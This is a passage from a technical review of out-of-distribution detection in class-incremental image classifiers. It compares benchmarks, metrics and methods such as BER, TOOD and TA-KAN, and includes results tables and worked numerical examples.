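- The network was more confident when it assigned an OOD image to a new class than when it assigned one to an old class. A detector would accept such images as members of a new class.

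Suppose the driving model has just learned e-scooter riders. It now gives a typical pedestrian a score of 0.6 and a rider 0.95. A person on a skateboard, which the model has never learned, looks like a rider and scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the model would reject the pedestrian and accept the skateboarder, and no threshold would let it accept the pedestrian and reject the skateboarder.

The AUROC fell quickly in the early steps and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling. Miao and colleagues infer that telling a forgotten class from OOD images is easier than remembering its label. But accuracy would fall even without forgetting, because the network has to choose among more classes, so the two curves are not a direct comparison of forgetting.

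### BER: an energy loss for each bias

Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER) trains the extra layer with two additional losses, one for each bias. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a large collection of outliers, whereas BER makes its own training material by blending images pixel by pixel.

The first loss concerns the new classes. BER takes two images x_i and x_j from different new classes and blends them with a random weight β between 0 and 1:

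x̄ = β · x_i + (1 − β) · x_j

A blend of an e-scooter rider and a cyclist shows neither class properly, so BER treats it as an OOD image. The new-class loss raises the energy scores S(x) of real new images and lowers those of the blends:

L_new = average over new images of max(0, m_ID − S(x))² + average over blends of max(0, S(x̄) − m_OOD)²

This is the two-margin loss of Liu and colleagues, with blends in place of outliers. The margins for ID and OOD images are m_ID and m_OOD.

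The second loss concerns the old classes. BER blends a stored old image m with a new image x, but it treats the result as a member of the old class and raises its score:

m̄ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · m

L_old = average over these blends of max(0, m_ID − S(m̄))²

The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 · (L_new + L_old). Miao and colleagues never use stored images of old classes to make artificial OOD images. The stored images are typical examples near the centre of their class, so treating blends of them as OOD would shrink the region the network assigns to that class.

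The formula for L_new above follows the stated purpose of BER. The preprint gives it with the opposite signs and swaps the margins of 27 and 5 that Liu and colleagues used for CIFAR-100. That version would push new images below a score of 5 and blends above 27. It also contradicts the usual two-margin loss, as found in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, part of the detection library that Gupta and colleagues used. A misprint is the most likely explanation, but the formula doesn't show which margins the experiments used.

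The blending in the second loss also does less than Miao and colleagues suggest. They write that it makes the few old images more diverse, but they set λ to 0.002. If λ is the blending weight, as in the formula, each blended image is 99.8% old image, and no pixel on the usual 0 to 255 scale changes by more than about half a level. The loss then effectively raises the scores of the stored images.

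### What each loss contributed

Miao and colleagues tested the two losses separately on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC for each OOD dataset.

| OOD dataset | Plain energy score | L_new only | L_old only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 71.3% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.7% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| MNIST | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| SVHN | 62.6% | 65.6% | 64.7% | 67.5% |
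| Textures | 56.2% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 62.6% |
| Places365 | 73.3% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| Average | 70.4% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 74.2% |

On average, L_new added 2.2 points, L_old added 1.6, and the two together added 3.8, the sum of the separate gains. This fits the claim that the losses correct different errors.

The average FPR95 fell from 83.7% to 78.9%, but more than half of that improvement came from MNIST's handwritten digits, where it fell from 62.4% to 46.0%. On CIFAR-10, whose images look most like the ID data, it fell only from 84.9% to 83.2%. The plain energy score did much worse on Textures and SVHN than on CIFAR-10, although OpenCIL classes those two as far-OOD.

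These figures come from iCaRL, where BER improved most on the energy score. Across the eight combinations of learner and dataset, the gain in AUROC ranged from 0.6 points (FOSTER on CIFAR-100) to 3.8. BER had the highest AUROC in all eight, but its lead over the next-best detector was between 0.1 and 0.9 points. With five or twenty tasks instead of ten, BER came first in only 8 of 16 combinations. ReAct often beat it on CIFAR-100, and NNGuide beat it on ImageNet with BiC.

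### Accuracy and detection in the larger benchmark

Gupta and colleagues tested each network after every task, treating all classes learned so far as ID and all later classes as OOD. The table shows six of their learners and joint training. ER-ACE is a replay method that limits how much training on new classes disturbs the old ones. Accuracy is the average over the steps of the ten-task sequence, and AUROC uses the maximum softmax probability as the OOD score.

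| Learner | Accuracy, 10 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 76.3% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| BiC | 62.0% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| DynamicER | 59.6% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| iCaRL | 57.7% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| ER-ACE | 57.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Plain replay | 54.4% | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| LwF | 45.6% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |

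Joint training reached an AUROC of about 74% regardless of how the classes were divided. The AUROC of the sequential learners in the table fell as the number of tasks grew. With ten tasks, the best of them was nine points below joint training. With twenty, DynamicER was four points above chance.

The learners rank differently by accuracy than by AUROC. LwF was 14 points less accurate than DynamicER, but its AUROC was three points higher. The replay methods MIR and RAR had average accuracies of only 45% and 51%, yet were among the strongest learners for detection.

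Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is necessary but not sufficient for good detection. The results for LwF, MIR and RAR suggest that "necessary" is too strong, at least at these accuracies. Accuracy still matters at the bottom of the range, where elastic weight consolidation ended the ten-task sequence at 9% accuracy and did poorly with every detector.

Udayangani and colleagues found the same mismatch when they varied only the classifier. They trained one pretrained network with prompts on 200 bird species in twenty tasks, using different last layers. A classifier that picks the nearest class mean reached 81.4% accuracy and 76.3% AUROC. An ordinary linear layer had a much lower accuracy, 61.7%, but a higher AUROC, 79.6%.

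### Simple scores and one exception

The most reliable detectors, which did well with most learners, used only the network's outputs: the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The Mahalanobis score and OpenMax, which both rely on distances to class means, scored much lower in almost all combinations. This agrees with the 2021 result of Aljundi and colleagues, although the learners and most of the detectors are different.

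The exception was iCaRL. The Mahalanobis score had its best result with this method, beating the same score on a jointly trained network by 12%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training based on class templates favours detectors that measure distances. But iCaRL is trained with replay and distillation, and uses its templates to classify test images.

At least two other explanations are possible. Gupta and colleagues trained iCaRL with a learning rate of 2.0 and the other learners with 0.1, which could change the geometry of the features. The jointly trained network may also have been a weak reference for this score. It continued training after each task, so its features changed too, and if its detector followed the benchmark's usual procedure, the means of old classes went out of date. A test with freshly computed means for both networks would separate the two explanations.

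The most accurate learner and the detector that works best with joint training are therefore not necessarily the best pair. Gupta and colleagues found that some pairs of individually weaker learners and detectors did better. Most of the best pairs combined a replay-based learner with the energy score or the largest logit.

### Training the learner for detection

Gupta and colleagues also changed the training of six learners in three ways:

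- LogitNorm normalises the length of the logits during training, so the network cannot reduce its loss just by making them larger.
- Outlier Exposure adds outliers to the training, here 300,000 images from the TinyImages collection.
- PixMix blends training images with pictures of fractals.

The table gives the change in average accuracy and in AUROC, in percentage points, for the ten-task sequence. The AUROC again uses the maximum softmax probability as the score.

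| Learner | LogitNorm | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | +0.1 / +1.4 | −3.7 / +2.4 | +1.0 / +2.0 |
| Plain replay | +2.4 / +3.7 | −0.3 / +6.9 | +2.1 / +3.2 |
| ER-ACE | 0.0 / +0.6 | −6.5 / +0.6 | −2.1 / +0.3 |
| BiC | −24.3 / +2.2 | −6.2 / +7.4 | +1.2 / +3.3 |
| iCaRL | −16.5 / −0.4 | −32.8 / −7.6 | +4.3 / +3.0 |
| LwF | −3.1 / −0.8 | −19.3 / −2.0 | +1.7 / +3.0 |
| DynamicER | +0.1 / +0.6 | +6.9 / +2.5 | +4.4 / +1.6 |

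Outlier Exposure produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. It raised the AUROC of plain replay and BiC by about seven points, but it cut iCaRL's accuracy from 57.7% to 24.9% and made its detection worse. LogitNorm lowered BiC's accuracy almost as much. BiC corrects recency bias by rescaling logits, which may not work well with training that already controls their size.

PixMix was the safest of the three methods. It improved accuracy and detection for every learner in the table except ER-ACE, which lost two points of accuracy. It also improved the Mahalanobis score's results by 5% to 10%, although the simple output scores still did better.

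With ten tasks, BiC with Outlier Exposure had the highest AUROC, 72.1%. Joint training reached 74.5% without outliers and 76.9% with the same outliers. With five tasks, both BiC and plain replay reached 74.1% with Outlier Exposure, the same as joint training without it. Outliers can thus make up for some of the harm from sequential training, provided that training on them doesn't disrupt the learner.

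### Outside data or future classes

Both benchmarks test iCaRL and BiC on CIFAR-100 in almost the same way, with ten tasks, a ResNet-32, 2,000 stored images and the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. Miao and colleagues used outside datasets as OOD data and measured AUROCs of 67.8% for iCaRL and 66.7% for BiC. Gupta and colleagues used future classes and measured 62.8% and 64.7%. These AUROCs are five points lower for iCaRL and two points lower for BiC, which puts BiC ahead. Part of the difference may come from training details, since the accuracies also differ slightly, but the main difference in design is the OOD data.

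Future classes are a natural choice of OOD data for a system that will learn what it detects. The driving model should flag e-scooter riders before it is trained on that class. Images of future classes also come from the same source as the ID data. Outside datasets test whether the model rejects things it will never learn, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road. They also let researchers use the same OOD images at every step, but researchers have to check those images for classes that appear anywhere in the sequence.

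ElAraby and colleagues also use outside data, but note that most work on continual learning uses unknown or future classes instead. They build on OpenCIL's step-by-step test but compute a separate AUROC for each task, while OpenCIL pools all ID images.

A third design compares the learned classes with those of the next task only. Udayangani and colleagues use it, as He and Zhu did in 2022. The table shows how each design's test changes when CIFAR-100 arrives in ten tasks of ten classes.

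| After task | ID classes | OOD data: outside datasets | OOD data: all future classes | OOD data: next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% of each dataset | 90 classes | 10 classes |
| 5 | 50 | 50% of each dataset | 50 classes | 10 classes |
| 9 | 90 | 90% of each dataset | 10 classes | 10 classes |
| 10 | 100 | All images | None | None |

When future classes serve as the OOD data, a sequence of N tasks allows only N − 1 tests, because no classes are left after the last task. The network has been through the most updates at that point, and a benchmark can still test it on data from outside the sequence.

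The future-class set also changes from step to step, so a falling AUROC may reflect harder images and not a worse detector. Suppose nine tasks remain after the first, and a detector separates the learned classes from eight of them with an AUROC of 90% and from the other with 60%. Its overall AUROC at that point is (8 × 90 + 60)/9 ≈ 87%. If the difficult task comes last, the AUROC is 60% after the ninth task, when only that task remains, although the detector has not changed. Testing against only the next task has the same problem, because each step uses a different group of classes.

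Averaging over several class orders reduces this effect, since a difficult group then appears at different points in the sequence. Gupta and colleagues used three orders, and Udayangani and colleagues also shuffled the tasks. Comparing two learners at the same step is safer than comparing one learner across steps, because both face the same ID and OOD classes.

### More classes make detection harder

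Even when the OOD images stay the same, a decline over the sequence may come from the growing number of classes rather than from sequential learning. A network trained on more classes has more ways to mistake a novel image for a familiar one. If each class independently had a 1% chance of accepting a given novel image, the chance that at least one accepts it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% with ten classes and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with a hundred.

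*MOS* (2021) measured the effect without continual learning by training classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class. With iNaturalist photographs as OOD data, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability rose from 21.0% at 50 classes to 63.4% at 1,000. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives an average increase from 17.3% to 76.9% for the same range.

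The MOS score reduces the problem by dividing the classes into groups of similar concepts and adding an "others" category to each group. A novel image should fall into "others" in every group. The score's FPR95 on iNaturalist rose by only 4.8 points over the same range.

Joint training is therefore the necessary control. A jointly trained network at the same step knows the same classes and faces the same OOD images, so the difference between the two networks measures how much learning in sequence harms detection. In the larger benchmark, learning ten tasks in sequence lowered AUROC by 9 to 16 points for the six learners in the table above. Miao and colleagues made a similar comparison with four detectors and also found that detection was worse than with the full training data. Their main results table has no column for joint training, so its AUROCs combine the effect of learning in sequence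 with the difficulty of having more classes.

### The ratio of ID to OOD images

Miao and colleagues also control the number of OOD images. At step t of T, they test with t/T of each OOD dataset, which keeps the ratio of ID to OOD images the same at every step. After the third of ten tasks on CIFAR-100, for example, they use 3,000 ID test images and 3,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Gupta and colleagues object that OpenCIL uses equal numbers of ID and OOD images, which they call an inflated scenario compared with the real world. The ratio is constant over the steps but equal only for some datasets. For CIFAR-100, there are 3.4 OOD images per ID image with the full Places365 set and about 0.6 with Textures. Using future classes as OOD data also produces unrealistic ratios, which range from nine OOD images per ID image after the first of ten tasks to nine ID images per OOD image after the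 ninth.

The ratio of ID to OOD images does not change the expected AUROC, which describes random pairs of one ID and one OOD image. In the experiments in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), AUROC stayed mostly flat as the share of positive cases changed, with small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare. FPR95 does not depend on the ratio either, because it is a share of the OOD images alone. A smaller sample does make both figures noisier, and OpenCIL's first step of ten uses only 200 of ImageNet-O's 2,000 images.

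Average precision, like AUPR, does depend on the ratio. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains that a random classifier's average precision equals the share of positive cases. If OOD is the positive class, a random detector would get 90% after the first task of the future-class test and 10% after the ninth, while its AUROC would be 50% both times. OpenCIL reports average precision in its appendix, and the constant ratio is necessary for that metric.

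Researchers disagree about whether a metric should depend on the ratio of positive to negative cases. *Metrics reloaded* gives a simulated example with few positive cases in which the AUROC is 0.95, which suggests a nearly perfect classifier, but the average precision is only 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this dependence is generally undesirable for comparing models because it biases the comparison. AUROC is the better choice for comparing learners across steps.

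Precision drops when novel objects are rare, as with the flagged batches in the incDFM section. The lowest FPR95 in OpenCIL's ten-task results on CIFAR-100 was 74.6%, for FOSTER with BER. At the FPR95 threshold, that detector flags 5% of ID images and about 25% of OOD images. If the driving model had the same rates and met one novel object for every thousand known ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms and catch the novel object a quarter of the time, so only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

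## Why detection gets worse as classes are added

In the larger of the two benchmarks, learning ten tasks in sequence lowered AUROC by 9 to 16 points compared with joint training. ElAraby and colleagues use the AUROC for each task to look for the causes in the scores and features.

### One AUROC per task

A task's OOD forgetting is its AUROC just after the network learns it, minus its AUROC at the end of the sequence. ElAraby and colleagues average this over all tasks except the last.

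Their second measure, the average incremental AUROC, covers the whole sequence. After each step, they average the AUROCs of all tasks learned so far, and at the end they average these figures over the steps. The table shows both measures calculated from invented results for three tasks.

| After learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of learned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | | | 95% |
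| Task 2 | 85% | 93% | | 89% |
| Task 3 | 70% | 83% | 94% | 82.3% |

OOD forgetting is 95 − 70 = 25 points for the first task and 93 − 83 = 10 for the second, or 17.5 on average. The average incremental AUROC is (95 + 89 + 82.3)/3 ≈ 88.8%. This is higher than the final 82.3% because it includes the early steps, before AUROC had fallen much. The first task has 61% of the total weight in this average because it is included at every step.

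Part of any OOD forgetting comes from the growing number of classes alone. Results for a jointly trained network would show how large that part is, but ElAraby and colleagues report none.

### Accuracy and detection come apart

ElAraby and colleagues tested five learners. Four (LwF, iCaRL, BiC and WA) also appear in the earlier benchmarks. The fifth, DER, is a replay method that stores the network's old outputs along with old images. For the main experiments, they split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, and used the OOD datasets from OpenOOD.

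They first checked whether changes in the features explain OOD forgetting. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two versions of a network arrange the same images in feature space. It is 1 if the arrangements match, so 1 − CKA measures how far the features have drifted. Across learners on CIFAR-10, drift correlated strongly with accuracy forgetting (r = 0.88) but only weakly with OOD forgetting (r = 0.37, p = 0.27).

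The second correlation is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence against a link. The p-value corresponds to about 11 data points, so the measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.3 to 0.8. Results for individual learners are more informative. WA and iCaRL had little feature drift but still showed substantial OOD forgetting, which fits the mismatch Gupta and colleagues found between the most accurate learners and the best detectors.

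The clearest example is iCaRL on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on the first task stayed high through all five tasks, while the AUROC of the energy score on that task fell by 35 points. One possible reason is that iCaRL normally classifies by the nearest class average, so its accuracy can stay high even when the logits get worse. The energy score is computed from the logits, so it gets worse with them. But the energy scores of first-task images also fell towards those of OOD images with the other learners that ElAraby and colleagues plotted.

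### The confidence gap

With iCaRL, the average energy score of first-task images fell from about 18 after the first task to about 6 after the fifth, while the scores of OOD images stayed between 6 and 8. The separation therefore shrank entirely because ID scores fell, and at some steps the median first-task image scored below the median OOD image. ElAraby and colleagues call the difference in score between old and new tasks the confidence gap.

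Accuracy can stay high despite this because the classification loss depends only on differences between logits. Suppose the driving model first gives a car picture the logits 18 for "car" and 8 for "pedestrian". After four more tasks with two classes each, the same picture gets 6 for "car", −4 for "pedestrian" and −3 for each of the eight new classes. The probability of "car" is still above 99.8%, so the loss is near zero and produces almost no correction. But the energy score has dropped from 18 to 6, so a novel picture with a score of 7 now ranks as more familiar than the car.

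Training on a new task raises the logits of its classes. Replaying old images keeps the old classes in the right order, but the loss doesn't hold their logits at the original level. Images of old classes can therefore get low scores even when the network still classifies them correctly.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Thresholds set early are the first thing to fail under this drift. A threshold of 12, set after the first task, accepts a typical first-task image, which scores 18, and rejects OOD images, which score 6 to 8. After the fifth task, the same threshold rejects the typical first-task image.

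Whether a new threshold helps depends on how the OOD scores changed. The table compares two hypothetical changes, both starting from an average score of 18 for old-class images and 7 for OOD images.

| Change after further training | Old-class images | OOD images | Threshold that separates the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| All scores fall by 11 | 7 | −4 | 2 |
| Only old-class scores fall | 6 | 7 | None |

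In the second row, the AUROC is unchanged and resetting the threshold solves the problem. In the third row, which resembles the iCaRL case, a threshold of 5 would accept the old classes but also the OOD images. The old threshold would reject the average old-class image in both rows, but AUROC falls only in the third.

Resetting the threshold also requires the right images. Udayangani and colleagues mention estimating it from the current task's data or from a small held-out set. The first option can fail if there is a confidence gap between new and old classes. If the newest classes score around 15 and the oldest around 6, a newly estimated threshold of 10 accepts most of the new images and rejects most of the old ones.

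Another approach is to keep the threshold fixed and stop the scores from shifting. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) does this with a frozen CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and texts in the same feature space. In its test, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes over time. The detector combines four scores that compare an image and its caption with the known classes. The threshold is a percentile of the ID scores at the first step and never changes. At each later step, training adjusts only two weights in the combined score and penalises any change in the share of ID images above the threshold.

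That penalty needs images of every class at every step. When the set of classes is fixed, the current data include them, but a class-incremental learner would need a replay buffer to apply the penalty to its old classes.

### Manifold crowding

The confidence gap affects scores computed from logits. ElAraby and colleagues describe a second problem, manifold crowding, which affects scores based on distances between features. As the network learns new classes, their images occupy parts of the feature space that used to be empty, so novel images end up closer to known classes.

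Suppose the driving model's class means are (4,0) for cars and (−4,0) for pedestrians, with the identity matrix as covariance. A novel input at (0,3) is a distance of 5 from both means, so its Mahalanobis score is −25. If the model then learns a class with its mean at (0,5), the distance to the nearest mean falls to 2 and the score rises to −4, even though the input and the old class means stay the same.

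ElAraby and colleagues measured the distance from each OOD image to its nearest ID neighbour, using iCaRL on CIFAR-10. The median fell from 2.20 after the first task to 1.59 after the fifth, a drop of 28%. Feature drift on the old tasks was low, so they attribute the decline to the new classes filling the feature space.

The measurement does not fully prove that. The distance to the nearest member of a set can only shrink or stay the same when the set grows, even if the added images do not harm detection. CKA also ignores uniform rescaling, so if all features had shrunk by 28%, the distances would have fallen by 28% too, CKA would have shown no drift, and detection would not have suffered. Distances between ID images at the same step would show whether the OOD images had moved closer relative to the spacing between ID images. CKA ignores rotations too, so low drift does not guarantee that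 stored class means are still valid.

A small synthetic experiment separates the two problems better. It has 16 classes, two per task. The points in each class cluster around centres on a sphere, and the OOD points lie in the middle. Training a small network on one task after another, with this geometry held constant, produced a gap of about 18 energy units between the newest task and the first. When the researchers instead kept the output layer the same size and made the clusters overlap, detection fell to chance. The second result shows how lost separation affects a detector, but it does not show how often continual learning causes that loss, because the researchers imposed the overlap themselves.

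### A separate energy for each task

ElAraby and colleagues' method, also called TOOD (Task-Aware OOD Score Calibration), corrects the confidence gap without retraining the network. It replaces the single energy score with one energy for each task t, computed from the logits of that task's classes only:

E_t(x) = log of the sum of exp(z_c) over the classes c of task t

It then runs a small set of stored images through the current network and computes μ_t, the average of E_t over the stored images of task t. The corrected energy is

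E_t(x) + (μ_new − μ_t)

where μ_new is the average for the newest task. The detection score is the largest corrected energy over all tasks.

Suppose the average energy is 6 for the old task and 12 for the new one. The correction adds 12 − 6 = 6 to every old-task energy and leaves the new-task energies unchanged.

| Input | Old and new energies | Largest | Corrected energies | Largest after correction |
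|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image from the old task | 6 and 2 | 6 | 12 and 2 | 12 |
| OOD image | 3 and 7 | 7 | 9 and 7 | 9 |

The raw maxima rank the OOD image above the ID image, and the corrected maxima put them in the right order. Adding 6 to both final scores would not have changed their order. The correction works because it is applied before the maximum is taken, so it could raise the ID image's score by 6 but the OOD image's by only 2.

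The correction can also make an OOD image score higher than an ID image. An ID image from the new task might have energies of 1 and 9, and an OOD image that faintly resembles an old class might have energies of 5 and 4. Their raw maximums are 9 and 5. After the correction, the ID image still scores 9, but the OOD image scores 11.

A variant of TOOD called Robust Anchor replaces the averages with medians, which outliers affect less, and equalises the spread of the energies. The main experiments also add half the difference between the two largest corrected energies to the score, because an ID image should clearly belong to one task. In the table's example, the scores become 12 + 5 = 17 for the ID image and 9 + 1 = 10 for the OOD image.

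The method needs to know which task each class came from, but not which task a test image comes from. Dividing each task's classes into finer groups lowered the average incremental AUROC by only 0.5 points. The choice of reference task doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts and rescales all corrected energies in the same way. Using the newest task as the reference puts old and new classes on the current scale, so one threshold can work for all of them.

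On CIFAR-10, results were unstable with fewer than 20 stored images in total and stopped improving between 50 and 100. Storing that many adds little for a replay method, but LwF normally keeps no old images, so TOOD has to set some aside for it.

### What the correction repairs

The table gives the average incremental AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data and three training runs. The TOOD results are for the version that shifts the averages.

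| Learner | Softmax | ViM | Mahalanobis | Energy | TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.0% | 63.9% | 58.4% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 65.7% | 61.1% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| DER | 69.0% | 61.1% | 59.3% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| WA | 74.2% | 77.9% | 54.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| LwF | 66.3% | 72.9% | 53.7% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

TOOD improved on the plain energy score with every learner, by 8.1 points for DER, 4.4 for BiC and at most one point for the other three. WA gained little because its weight rescaling already keeps old and new logits on a similar scale.

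With DER, most of TOOD's gain disappears when it is compared with the maximum softmax probability, which reached 69.0% without any stored images. Softmax does not change when all of an image's logits fall by the same amount, as they nearly did for the car picture, so TOOD mainly fixed a weakness of the energy score that softmax did not have.

The small gain on iCaRL is surprising, since ElAraby and colleagues use this learner to illustrate the problem and show TOOD recovering most of the 35 points lost on the first task. In a five-task sequence, the first task's AUROC after the last step counts for 1/25 of the average incremental AUROC. Recovering 30 points there would alone raise the average by 1.2 points, twice the actual gain of 0.6. Unless the plotted run was unusual, TOOD must have lowered the AUROC for other tasks or steps. This may be because the calibration images come from the replay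 buffer. The network has trained on them repeatedly, so they may score higher than new images of the same classes, which would make the correction for old tasks too small.

On CIFAR-100 with iCaRL, TOOD reached at most 58.9%, compared with 58.1% for the energy score and 61.5% for softmax. On the same dataset, BiC improved from 65.6% to 68.8%, and WA did not improve.

With iCaRL on CIFAR-10, BER, the fine-tuning method from OpenCIL, scored 73.5% and TOOD scored 66.5%. TOOD scored higher in the other three comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The BER figures come from a single run. BER also needs ten epochs of training after each task, while TOOD needs one pass over the stored images.

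Longer sequences gave mixed results. In a single run on ImageNet-1K split into 100 tasks, shifting the averages raised BiC from 59.2% to 65.2% and DER from 70.2% to 71.4%, but lowered WA from 70.1% to 65.7%. ElAraby and colleagues call WA's drop marginal, although it is 4.4 points. With 100 corrected energies per image, an OOD image has many chances of getting a high value, which may have outweighed the benefit for a learner with little drift.

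They also tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, again in single runs. On CIFAR-100, TOOD raised WA from 60.9% to 68.3% and left DER at about 63%. Both networks were far more accurate on the latest task (roughly 86%) than on older ones (at most 30%). Since this imbalance was similar in both, the size of the confidence gap better explains why TOOD helped WA more than DER.

Dividing each task's energy by its spread without also shifting the averages to a common level lowered AUROC by 3.6 points on average, while the full TOOD method raised it by 3.1, so the shift is essential. Applying the same normalisation to distances in feature space lowered AUROC by 0.8 points. In the synthetic experiment, TOOD recovered up to 5.1 points of the drop caused by the confidence gap, but almost nothing when the classes overlapped. TOOD does not fix crowding, which ElAraby and colleagues leave to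 methods that change the features during training.

### A frozen encoder still favours new classes

Drifting features cannot fully explain the decline, because the prompt-based model of Udayangani and colleagues has a frozen encoder and still separates older classes from OOD images less well than it separates new ones. If all tasks share one threshold, images of older classes would therefore be more likely to fall below it.

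Their remedy, TA-KAN, changes the classifier head. An ordinary last layer multiplies each feature by a weight. Their Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) head instead passes each feature through several bell-shaped curves with evenly spaced centres, then learns a weight for every curve and class. A feature value activates mainly the nearby curves, so training on new images mostly changes the weights for the feature values those images have, which limits forgetting.

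The response of a curve with centre c to a feature value z is

exp(−(z − c)² / (2(αs)²))

where s is the spacing between centres and α sets the width. If the old class has a value of 0 and a novel input has a value of 1, and the spacing is 1, the curve centred at 0 responds with 1 to the old class. Its response to the novel input is 0.61 with α = 1 and 0.14 with α = 0.5. The narrow curve tells the two apart much better. But if α is small for every task, members of the same class that differ slightly also look different, and accuracy falls.

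TA-KAN therefore gives older tasks narrower curves. In a sequence of N tasks, task t gets the width

α_t = α_min + (t − 1)/(N − 1) · (1 − α_min)

With five tasks and α_min = 0.5, the widths are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. All tasks share the same weights. The model is given the task during training but has to predict it at test time. Each task is represented by learned vectors called prompt keys, and the model picks the task whose keys best match the image's features from the frozen encoder.

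The schedule requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. Udayangani and colleagues suggest giving any extra tasks a width of 1. If a sequence ran far beyond its planned length, many old tasks would have the same wide curves as new ones, and the adaptation would no longer protect them.

They add a geometric score that also uses the keys. If k is the highest cosine between the image's features and any key, the final score is

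maximum softmax probability · (k + 1)/2

If a car image and a novel image both have a softmax probability of 0.9, but the car image has a cosine of 0.6 and the novel image 0.2, their scores are 0.72 and 0.54. Computing this score requires only the keys, whereas most distance-based detectors need stored images.

The next table gives results after the final task on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, averaged over sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks. All rows use the maximum softmax probability, and the last row adds the geometric score.

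| Classifier head | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.7% | 78.8% | 68.0% |
| KAN, α = 1 for all tasks | 63.5% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| KAN, narrow curves for all tasks | 60.1% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| TA-KAN | 58.0% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| TA-KAN with geometric score | 55.8% | 84.4% | 78.0% |

Replacing the linear head with a standard KAN head raised AUROC the most, by 3.2 points. The task-dependent widths added 2.0 points and the geometric score added 0.5. Uniformly narrow curves helped detection less than the task-dependent widths and lowered accuracy by two points.

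The gains were smaller on the other datasets. On ImageNet-R with ten tasks, the full method had an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 86.3% for the linear head. Udayangani and colleagues suggest that narrow curves work better for bird species, which differ in small details, than for ImageNet-R, where one class can include sketches, cartoons and origami. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, a standard KAN head with He and Zhu's corrected softmax score outperformed the full method, 92.2% to 91.3%.

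The benefit also depends on the detection score. With the energy score, task-dependent widths lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.3 points compared with a standard KAN head in all six tests on CUB-200 and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R, the standard head with the energy score beat the full method with softmax at all three sequence lengths for which the researchers compared scores. Narrower curves produce weaker total responses, which may lower the logits of old classes and widen the confidence gap. Softmax would be less affected.

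### Models that compare images with texts

In CLIP-like models, adding a class can be as simple as adding a text such as "a photo of a cyclist". The model compares an image with the text of every class, and the largest cosine similarity can serve as the detection score. A longer list of texts can therefore make novel images look more familiar, even if the model's weights don't change.

Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, prove that if a detector pools the class texts of all tasks so far and keeps a fixed threshold, the share of OOD images it accepts can never fall as classes are added. The detector scores an image by its largest cosine with any class text, and adding texts cannot lower that maximum. For example, if an image of an e-scooter rider has a cosine of 0.22 with "car" and 0.20 with "pedestrian",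 a detector with a threshold of 0.25 rejects it. If "cyclist" is then added and has a cosine of 0.27 with the image, the detector accepts it.

This is the same effect as manifold crowding, but the features don't change. The proof is about the largest cosine. If the model converts the cosines to softmax probabilities, each new text also increases the denominator, so the score can rise or fall.

Sekeh and Wisell count images from earlier tasks as OOD, because their detector is supposed to accept only the current environment. In class-incremental learning those images are ID, and accepting them is correct. But the inequality holds for every image, including images of classes that the model never learns. The paper also gives a lower bound on AUROC for a detector that uses the texts of one environment,

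AUROC ≥ η² / (η² + ν)

where η is the difference between the average ID and OOD scores and ν is the sum of their variances. With a difference of 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.05, the bound is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67%. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 92%, so the bound is cautious. The paper has no experiments.

Fine-tuning CLIP on each task can also make scores from different tasks hard to compare. CLIP's image and text features lie in separate regions, with a gap between them. Wang and Guo (2026), in *GR4CIL*, trained a separate image module for each task and measured the average similarity between images and class texts. During training, the image features moved away from the texts of other classes, which widened the gap and left it at a different size for each task. A module with a small gap can give a high score to an image from another task.

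Like the confidence gap, their explanation involves scores from different tasks ending up on different scales, but they do not link the differences to the age of a task. Their method adds a correction learned from the directions in feature space that the texts do not cover. They use the corrected scores to choose which module handles an image, not to test how well the model rejects novel images.

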